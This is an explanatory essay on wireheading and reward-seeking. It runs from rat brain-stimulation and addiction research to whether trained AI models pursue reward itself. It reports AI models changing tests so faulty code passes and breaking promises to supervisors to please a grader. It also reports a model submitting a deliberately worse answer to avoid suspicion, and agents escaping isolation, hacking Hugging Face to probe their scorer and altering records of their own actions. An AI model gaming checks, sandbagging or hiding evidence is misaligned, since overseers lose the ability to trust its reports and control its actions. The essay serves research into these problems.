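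A better source for the starvation claim is Routtenberg and Lindy's *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation* (1965), an experiment on rats deprived of food. The rats could eat only during a single hour each day, when they could press for either food or stimulation. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent so much of that hour on stimulation that they starved. The time limit matters a great deal, because a rat that has all day can do both. When Elliot Valenstein and Bernard Beer gave rats continuous access to stimulation, food and water in 1964, the animals kept eating and sleeping.

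In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz offered hungry rats a choice between stimulation and food, and thirsty rats a choice between stimulation and water. Rats that preferred stimulation to food also preferred it to water. But when the stimulation came regardless of what the rats did, they ate and drank nearly as much as usual. Rossi and Stutz concluded that stimulation competes with food as a stronger reward rather than switching off hunger. The rats did give up what they needed for a signal, but only under a schedule that forced them to choose.

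### Rats with something better to do

Drugs also act on the brain's reward circuits, and rats will press levers to get them. For a long time, most experiments offered the rats no other reward.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues (2007) made rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. Neither larger doses of cocaine nor a history of escalating cocaine use reversed the preference. Marco Venniro and colleagues (2018) let rats choose between a drug (heroin or methamphetamine) and time with another rat. The rats chose company, even those that scored high on a test of addiction. They did so less reliably when the researchers delayed the company or punished them for choosing it.

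These results are evidence against the idea that animals always choose a drug that triggers reward directly over other rewards. They are weaker evidence about whether rats maximise reward, because sweetness and company are rewarding too. A perfect reward maximiser would also take the saccharin if it produced more reward than the cocaine.

Most people who try a drug do not become dependent on it. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used a large American survey from the early 2000s to estimate the lifetime chance that someone who tries a substance will become dependent on it.

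| Substance | Estimated lifetime chance of dependence after first use |
|---|---|
| Nicotine | 67.5% |
| Alcohol | 22.7% |
| Cocaine | 20.9% |
| Cannabis | 8.9% |

The figures are old, and drug supplies have changed since. They also cover only people who chose to try the substance, and these people may differ from those who refused. Still, nicotine comes first by a wide margin, though hardly anyone would call it the most intense pleasure on the list. Dependence evidently has a lot to do with how often a person repeats a small reward, in what circumstances, and how unpleasant it is to stop.

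### A few people with electrodes

The human evidence from brain stimulation is thin, and much of it comes from experiments nobody should repeat. From the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in psychiatric patients. In 1972 he and Charles Moan described a man whose sexual orientation they were trying to change. They gave him a button that stimulated his brain, for three hours at a time. He pressed it as many as 1,500 times in a session and protested when they took it away.

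A better-documented case is a woman with an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) reported that at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

An agent like AIXI would never ask for that. If she had been maximising the stimulation, losing the device could only have made things worse for her. Her request suggests that she had other aims, and that the stimulation could override them while it was available. But we cannot tell from a handful of patients, most of them already ill, how people in general would react.

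### Is brain reward something that people maximise?

By definition, AIXI's reward is a single number, and the agent chooses its actions to maximise the expected total. Nothing in the brain is known to have either property.

Olds's rat experiments are evidence against reward being a single number. Hunger made rats press more at some electrode sites but not at others, and testosterone affected pressing at a different set of sites. One castrated rat with an electrode in the caudate nucleus stopped pressing when its testosterone was low, even at the highest current, and started again after an injection. Across 16 animals, testosterone tended to lower the rate at sites where hunger raised it. Olds inferred that the brain has several reward systems that serve different drives. These systems may feed into a common total, but the experiments do not show that they do.

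The second property is harder to check, because reward could guide behaviour in two different ways. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, summarises the usual account. When something good happens, the brain releases the chemical dopamine, which makes the animal more likely to repeat what it has just done in similar circumstances. On this account, an animal can learn from dopamine all its life without ever aiming for it, just as a child can learn good manners from praise and later be polite when nobody is there to praise her.

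The difference appears when the agent has never tried a source of reward. Aslanides's simulated agent went straight for the blue tile before it had ever stepped on one, because it predicted a huge reward there. A person who has only been trained by reward has no such pull towards heroin before her first dose, because heroin has not yet reinforced any of her behaviour. We don't need to credit her with wisdom or willpower to explain why she refuses it. After a few doses, heroin has begun to train her, and her behaviour may change whatever she thinks of the drug.

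Herd and colleagues point out, however, that things that predict reward become rewarding themselves, which is how people come to care about money or stamps. A person who has often enjoyed new pleasures may come to value novelty in pleasure for its own sake, and then the idea of a pleasure machine will attract her before she has used one. In this way, training can produce something close to an aim of getting reward. Herd and colleagues also note that people seem to work out the consequences of their actions for only some decisions, because doing so takes much more computation than repeating what has been rewarded before. The same person may therefore plan at some times and act from habit at others.

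"Reward" in the everyday sense covers both wanting and liking, which depend on partly separate brain systems. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine. The rats would not go and get food, but when sugar touched their tongues they made the same facial movements of enjoyment as healthy rats. A rat that presses 5,000 times an hour certainly wants the current in some sense, but the pressing doesn't show how much the rat enjoys it. This question doesn't arise for AIXI, because its reward only counts towards the total.

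### Why would someone refuse?

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogue of the rat's lever for an agent that maximises reward. He says he does not become a methamphetamine addict himself because he can foresee that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his wife. He values them now, so he judges that future to be a bad one. An agent with a model-based utility function decides in the same way, and Hibbard takes this as a sign that such functions are the natural way to avoid wireheading.

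A pure reward maximiser would also turn down methamphetamine. Suppose ordinary life brings a reward of 5 a year for 40 years, while the drug brings 10 in the first year and 2 a year for the remaining 39. The total reward is 200 for ordinary life and 88 for the drug. Refusing the drug makes sense whether or not someone is a pure reward maximiser, so the example doesn't show whether Hibbard is one.

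Separating these two ways of choosing requires a drug without drawbacks. Herd and colleagues imagine an implant that puts its owner in lasting ecstasy but pauses long enough for her to look after her physical needs. Someone who judges the implant by her present goals will refuse it, like the chess player that kept its utility function, while someone who adds up future reward will accept it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar test in 1974. He imagined an experience machine that would give you any experiences you liked and make you think they were real. Nozick expected people to refuse it, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. When researchers ask people whether they would use the machine, most say no.

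But refusing also means keeping the life one already has, and people tend to prefer what they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the scenario to control for this. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in such a machine and could now leave it. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay. When he told them they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% did. When he told them they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half still chose to stay.

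If people valued contact with reality above everything else, nearly everyone should have chosen to leave the machine, so attachment to the familiar must explain much of the usual refusal to plug in. But the reversed version is also biased, because leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. It is hard to design a version that tests only whether people prefer pleasure or reality. The respondents also know that the choice is hypothetical.

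An essay on the website Reducing Suffering uses a formula to explain why people refuse to plug in. A parent's utility might be her own happiness plus half the happiness of each of her two children. If everyone's happiness is now 6, her total is 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. A machine would raise her own happiness to 10, but without her the children's would fall to 1. By her present values that future is worth 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11, so she refuses, even though the machine would make her believe that the children were fine. The essay treats this as the reason people do not plug in. But by the same formula, she should accept if the machine could raise her happiness to 12, and someone without close ties should accept for any gain. That fits the divided answers De Brigard got better than it fits the idea that people in general are immune to the machine's appeal.

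### Defences that have nothing to do with judgement

People may also hold back because they can't trigger reward directly, or because someone stops them. According to the essay on Reducing Suffering, the parts of the brain that make decisions aren't wired to the connections that store beliefs, so a man running from a predator cannot calm himself by deciding to believe he is on a beach. He has even less access to his own dopamine. Ring and Orseau's agent could send the delusion box any program, a kind of control no person has ever had.

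Evolution has probably weakened some shortcuts to reward. Where a drug is common, the animals that enjoy it least will leave more offspring. Boredom and a full stomach also limit how long any one pleasure lasts. The septal rats slowed down after a while, but for an AIXI that has set its reward to 1, the reward doesn't lose value with repetition.

Society also has protections against wireheading. Tyler, in *The Wirehead Problem*, attributes the small number of wireheads to policing and other countermeasures, and Yampolskiy adds religious rules and rehabilitation programmes. These protections make the low number of addicts hard to interpret, because it could mean that most people don't want to trigger reward directly, or that most people who want to can't.

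### Forgers, cheats and contraception

Yampolskiy and Tyler think wireheading is much more common among people than drug use suggests. In each of their examples, someone gets a reward without doing what the reward was there to promote. Tyler lists bank robbers, forgers, and executives who falsify accounts to push up the share price. Yampolskiy adds students who hack into school computers to change their grades, companies that buy favourable reviews, and couples who use contraception, which separates sexual pleasure from the reproduction it evolved to encourage.

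Most of these people are not fooling themselves. A forger wants what money buys, and forged notes buy it, so he succeeds by his own standard, though not by that of the society that issues the money. A man who added six zeros to his bank statement and felt rich would be doing the human equivalent of using the delusion box. People hardly ever do that, because they know the number on the paper is not what they want. Couples who use contraception are more like the forger. If evolution counts as a designer, they have defeated its purpose, but they never shared that purpose.

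The list is therefore good evidence of reward hacking. People readily exploit other people's measures because they have goals of their own, as Hibbard's account would predict. Only the drugs on the list are a problem for that account.

Yampolskiy explains those cases by arguing that people have no explicit reward function and choose their goals arbitrarily, so until someone finds a goal worth keeping, wireheading is as good a goal as any other. He expects people with a strong commitment, such as a cause or a child, to resist best. That may well be true, but it is hard to test, because if we judge how committed people were by whether they gave in, no result could count against the explanation.

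Hibbard's reasoning works only if an agent can foresee how a change will affect it. An agent that predicted this correctly 99% of the time would still make one bad change in every hundred, and people who try a new pill are much less accurate than that. Someone can judge the future entirely by her present values and still become an addict because she expected to be one of those who could stop.

### How far people count as a test

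A person who is dependent on heroin remains a general intelligence. Tyler notes that addicts still need money for the drug, and getting it every day can take a good deal of planning. Any definition of general intelligence that includes people must include addicts, so it cannot exclude AIXI just because AIXI would take control of its reward. A defender of the disqualification view could instead require that a general intelligence be *able* to refuse, but that is a requirement about goals, and an addict's ability to reason doesn't depend on whether she meets it.

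Many people who could easily buy a drug never do, which is a problem for the shared-feature view. It shows that human-level generality does not force an agent to take every shortcut to reward that it knows of. Defenders of the view can reply that real drugs are poor shortcuts, and that a more capable agent would build a better one and have full access to its own workings. Nobody has offered people a safe and permanent version of Herd's implant, so this reply has not been refuted.

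Even if such an implant existed and most people chose it, their general intelligence would not be the obvious explanation. Rats took to the lever within a minute or two, and their intelligence is much less general than ours. Rats and people both have brains that learn from reward, and many trained AI systems learn from reward too.

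## Do trained AI systems pursue reward itself?

AIXI chooses each action by calculating which one has the highest expected reward. Engineers train a neural network with reward by letting it act, then adjusting it so that the actions that earned reward become more likely. They don't write an aim into the network, so whether it ends up aiming at reward depends on what the training produces, as it does for people, whose brains also learn from reward.

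### What reward does during training

In a simple training method called REINFORCE, each action changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the network gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The term after $R$ is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of the action. A larger reward therefore increases that probability more, and a reward of 0 leaves the weights unchanged.

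The formula uses only the actions the network tried. Suppose a robot is learning to put rubbish in a bin, and its trainer gives it reward by pressing a button. The robot could press the button itself, but at each step its network gives this a probability of only 1 in 100,000. If that probability doesn't change, the robot has about a 10% chance of pressing the button at least once in 10,000 steps. If it never does, the reward it would have got by pressing the button has no effect on the network. AIXI would estimate the value of pressing the button before ever doing so.

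Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that trained agents do not generally aim at reward. On his account, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it. A robot that has just put a can in the bin was probably attending to the can and the bin, so the reward makes it better at noticing rubbish and picking it up. The reward would strengthen an interest in reward only if that interest was already guiding the robot's choices.

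A common reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching the bin, and the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. In a 2022 experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, an agent that earned reward for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

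Theorems showing that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward assume that the agent tries everything often enough. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would have to travel across the world to take a drug just because it was extremely rewarding. He also expects a robot that already cares about rubbish, and understands the button, not to press it. Pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead, so less rubbish would reach the bin.

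Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward, but he doesn't think that trained systems become more like AIXI as they improve. His argument is mainly about methods like REINFORCE, which adjust the network's choices directly and don't plan with a model of the world. In 2025 he conceded that he had overlooked the fact that language models learn from a vast amount of text before anyone trains them with reward, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. He thinks experiments should settle the question.

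### Can training produce an agent that aims at reward?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that a training method can produce a network that works quite differently from the method. In his example, one of two levers gives a reward. A network that receives no information can learn only to prefer one lever. If the reward comes from the left lever throughout training and then moves to the right one, the network keeps choosing left until a lot more training reverses the preference.

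If the levers swap from time to time during training, a network whose inputs include its recent rewards may learn to respond to a swap by trying the old lever a few times and then switching. It will still do this after training stops and its weights no longer change.

Suppose the better lever pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, and the odds that the levers have just swapped are 1 to 1,000. The lever that was better is four times as likely to fail if they have swapped, so five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by $4^5 = 1{,}024$. A swap is then slightly more likely than not, and the network should change levers. REINFORCE can produce a network that behaves as if it made this calculation, although REINFORCE itself doesn't make it.

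This refutes the idea that a simple training method can produce only habits. It doesn't show that the network would take control of the mechanism that delivers the levers' rewards, which is a different kind of action from any it tried in training.

Cohen argues in the Hear This Idea interview that an agent that has to master one unfamiliar video game after another needs some observation, such as the score, to learn what counts as success in each game. It could in principle tamper with whatever observation it uses. Similarly, a chat assistant that aims to hear "perfect, that's great" could interfere with its microphone.

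He also doubts that a system could become far better than people at getting reward without trying to get it. But a robot that cares only about rubbish could earn nearly all the available reward wherever tampering is impossible. A robot that cares about reward would behave differently only if it had a chance to tamper, and that chance may never arise in ordinary training.

Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet many people don't make reproduction their aim. Cohen thinks this is a poor guide to future AI, because evolution is slow and selects only on what really happens. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. A training method with a good model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations, including ones where the usual route to reward no longer works. Such tests would favour reward seekers only if the method counted reward that the agent got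 by tampering.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Cohen says that a program believes its reward comes from winning at chess, while others would say that it wants to win at chess. The substantive question is what the program would do if it found another way to get the reward. An agent can know where its reward comes from and still not want that reward. Someone playing a video game, for example, may use the score to learn how to play well but have no interest in getting a high score by cheating.

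### Which systems come closest to AIXI?

Systems that compare expected rewards when they act resemble AIXI more than those that only repeat what training strengthened.

| System | Does it compare rewards when it acts? | Could it go for a source of reward it has never used? |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained by REINFORCE or a similar method | Not necessarily | Only if its training happens to generalise that way |
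| Network that also sees its recent rewards | It can learn to | Perhaps, if the source resembles those in training |
| Language model that writes several answers, from which a program picks the one with the highest predicted reward | Yes, but only among those answers | Only if one of the answers uses it |
| AlphaZero, which searches through future moves in chess or Go | Yes, by the estimated chance of winning | No, because the rules it searches contain no such source |
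| Agent that learns a model of its environment and reward, and plans with it | Yes | Yes, if its model predicts a high reward there |

The last of these is the closest to AIXI, and Cohen's argument applies to it most directly. Turner suspects that the most important factor is how much of its computation a system uses to search for good actions when it acts.

Today's language models are hard to place in the table. Engineers use reward to train them to write code and use tools, and the models often reason at length before acting. That reasoning can include predictions about what a grader will reward, though no part of the program requires such predictions.

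### Four explanations for the same behaviour

Suppose a language model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, and it changes the tests so that its faulty program passes. At least four explanations are possible.

| Explanation | Why the model changes the tests |
|---|---|
| Learned habit | Changing tests earned reward in training, and the model repeats it |
| Pursuit of the task as literally scored | It aims for the tests to pass, by whatever means |
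| Pursuit of reward itself | It aims for a high reward, and passing the tests is a way to get one |
| Pursuit of another goal | It aims at something else, such as avoiding further training, and expects a high score to help |

Altering the tests would be reward hacking under all four explanations, and a developer who saw only the altered tests could not tell which explanation was right. Only a model that pursues reward itself has AIXI's aim. Carson Denison and colleagues studied reward tampering in language models in 2024, but more recent work gives better evidence about the motive.

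### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to please its grader should behave differently if it comes to believe the grader wants something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Apollo Research and OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

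The researchers taught models the grader's preferences by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the preferences as facts. Telling a model the preferences directly would be a poor test, because a capable model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the models no behaviour to imitate.

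Early versions of the experiment failed because a model that learned from the documents that the grader liked a certain coding style often concluded that users liked it too, so it could have adopted the style to please either. The researchers therefore made the grader's preferences conflict with another party's, and trained two copies of each model with those preferences swapped. For example, one copy learned that the grader wanted single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership wanted double ones, and the other copy learned the reverse.

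The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{leadership does not}) - R(\text{leadership wants } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

Here $f$ is the style and $R$ is the share of programs that use it. If 80% of the first copy's programs used single quotation marks and 30% of the second copy's did, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A fixed habit would produce a gap of about zero, and loyalty to the leadership would produce a negative gap.

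To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of coding tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, rose during the run. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, such as one between users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

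In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents led it to believe either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
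|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A habit of breaking promises cannot explain this, because the later version nearly always kept its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty. A similar pattern appeared in a task where the model could succeed by falsifying a report.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by changing the tests. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents did not mention the models' method of cheating, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something beyond that method.

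These are the best results so far against the view that trained models have only narrow habits, but they don't show that the models pursue reward itself. A model that aims to do well by whatever standard applies to its task would also follow the grader, as would one that pursues a high score for some other reason. Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that pursues it as a means. The rising trend also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks, so other runs could turn out differently.

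Other reported evidence is less direct. A version of o3 was asked for an odd number, noticed that its grader rewarded even ones, and gave an even number. Anthropic reports that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. When Anthropic suppressed a similar internal representation in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Thinking about the grader was therefore helping that model earn reward, but it could have helped whatever the model's final aim was.

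One case is hard to explain as a simple wish for the highest score. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model might do this to protect its reward in the long run, or it might have some other reason to avoid getting caught.

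### Cheating on a test of ability

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as any attempt to exploit a fault in the test or use a strategy the task did not allow.

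METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored cheating. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, while counting it as success gave over 270 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave about 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the longest tasks then had no data. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

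All four explanations fit the cheating. A habit from training could carry over into a test, and a model trying to get the task counted as passed would look for shortcuts. Pursuit of reward itself fits a little less easily, because METR was testing the model, not training it, so a high score brought no reward. The model would have had to mistake the test for training or treat any score as if it were reward. METR also says that its prompts and task wording may have affected how often the model cheated.

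OpenAI told METR about other incidents, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence could serve a goal beyond the task, or just protect a score the model had got by cheating. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. If later models cheated much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection.

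### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran many AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

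Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Each task required secret data as proof of success, and the agents soon worked out how to generate this data without doing the task. They did not simply submit it, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had never implemented such a check, so the shortcut would have worked.

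The agents spent much of the next few days trying to fool a check that did not exist. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. At least 20% of the agents in METR's sample showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% altered them in small tests. When they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than the people who ran the test.

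A narrow habit of cheating explains this poorly. The agents had an answer that would have passed but withheld it because of what they believed about the scorer. They also ran experiments to find out what affected the score, which resembles Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's prediction that an advanced agent would investigate the source of its reward.

The behaviour fits well with agents pursuing the task as literally scored, if that means scored in the way they believed the scorer worked. Most of it also fits with agents pursuing reward itself, but this is harder to establish because they were again taking a test.

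Some agents also ran experiments that risked ruining their own tasks but gave useful information to the others. AIXI would do this only if it expected the experiment to increase its own reward. A similar motive could explain some of these cases, because a successful experiment might also have made the volunteer's own task easier. Many volunteers also had little to lose, because they had nearly run out of resources or believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But METR also reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, which looks like a goal other than the agent's own score.

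The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. It also relied heavily on AI models, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read the records. The agents' written reasoning is useful evidence of what they believed about the scorer, but weaker evidence of why they cared about it.

### When reward hacking spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in the kind of training companies use for their products. They found that a model rewarded for behaviour its developers did not intend can also start to misbehave in situations unlike those in training, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

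*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reports that misalignment rose clearly at about the time models learned to reward hack, and did not rise in training runs where they never learned to. When the training instructions presented hacking as acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, models still hacked, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack.

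When a model that learned to cheat by changing tests also misbehaves in unrelated situations, the best explanation may be that it learned something general from cheating against its instructions, such as a tendency to ignore what people want. It is less likely to learn this when the instructions permit the cheating. A narrow habit of changing tests should not affect behaviour in unrelated situations, and pursuit of reward doesn't explain the misbehaviour well unless the model predicts that a grader would reward it there too.

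The effect of the instructions supports part of Turner's argument. Both groups of models earned reward by hacking but behaved differently elsewhere, so the reward alone did not determine what they learned. But inoculation is not a complete solution. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether documents could replace the instructions. Training on synthetic documents made a model say that reward hacking was compatible with good behaviour, and it kept saying so under hostile questioning and in debate. But this did not prevent the wider misalignment. A model can apparently state a belief that has little influence on what it learns. This is a reason for caution about experiments that depend on such documents, especially when they find no effect. Højmark and colleagues' main results are less vulnerable to this problem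 because the documents changed their models' behaviour.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could separate all four explanations by changing what a model believes about its grader, if it also distinguished the test result, the reward and the consequences of the reward. Researchers could start with a model known to change tests in order to pass them, train three copies of it on different documents, and give each copy the same coding task.

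One copy would learn that the grader ignores the tests and rewards short programs. A second would learn that passing the tests is still the official standard, but that a fault records a reward of 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. It would also learn that engineers retrain any model with a low recorded reward. The third would learn about the same fault but believe that engineers ignore the recorded reward and retrain models that fail the tests.

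Suppose that the "other goal" is to avoid retraining. The explanations then predict the following:

| What the copy believes | Habit | Task as literally scored | Reward itself | Avoiding retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards short programs | Changes the tests | Writes a short program | Writes a short program | Writes a short program |
| The record is reversed, and engineers act on the record | Changes the tests | Changes the tests | Fails on purpose | Fails on purpose |
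| The record is reversed, and engineers act on the test results | Changes the tests | Changes the tests | Fails on purpose | Changes the tests |

Each explanation predicts a different column. AIXI would match the column for reward itself if the recorded number were its reward input. Højmark and colleagues' experiments correspond to the first row, so they can rule out a fixed habit but cannot distinguish between the other explanations.

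One difficulty with the experiment is that a model might have a goal that nobody thought to include, such as helping other agents, and a different goal would need a different version of the last row. The copies would also have to act on the beliefs, not just repeat them, and believe the situation was real. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between grader and user directly in a prompt, one model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that.

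A model might also match different columns in different kinds of work. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, because a model may think about graders when it writes code but hardly at all in conversation. A clear result on coding tasks would therefore not show what the same model pursues elsewhere.
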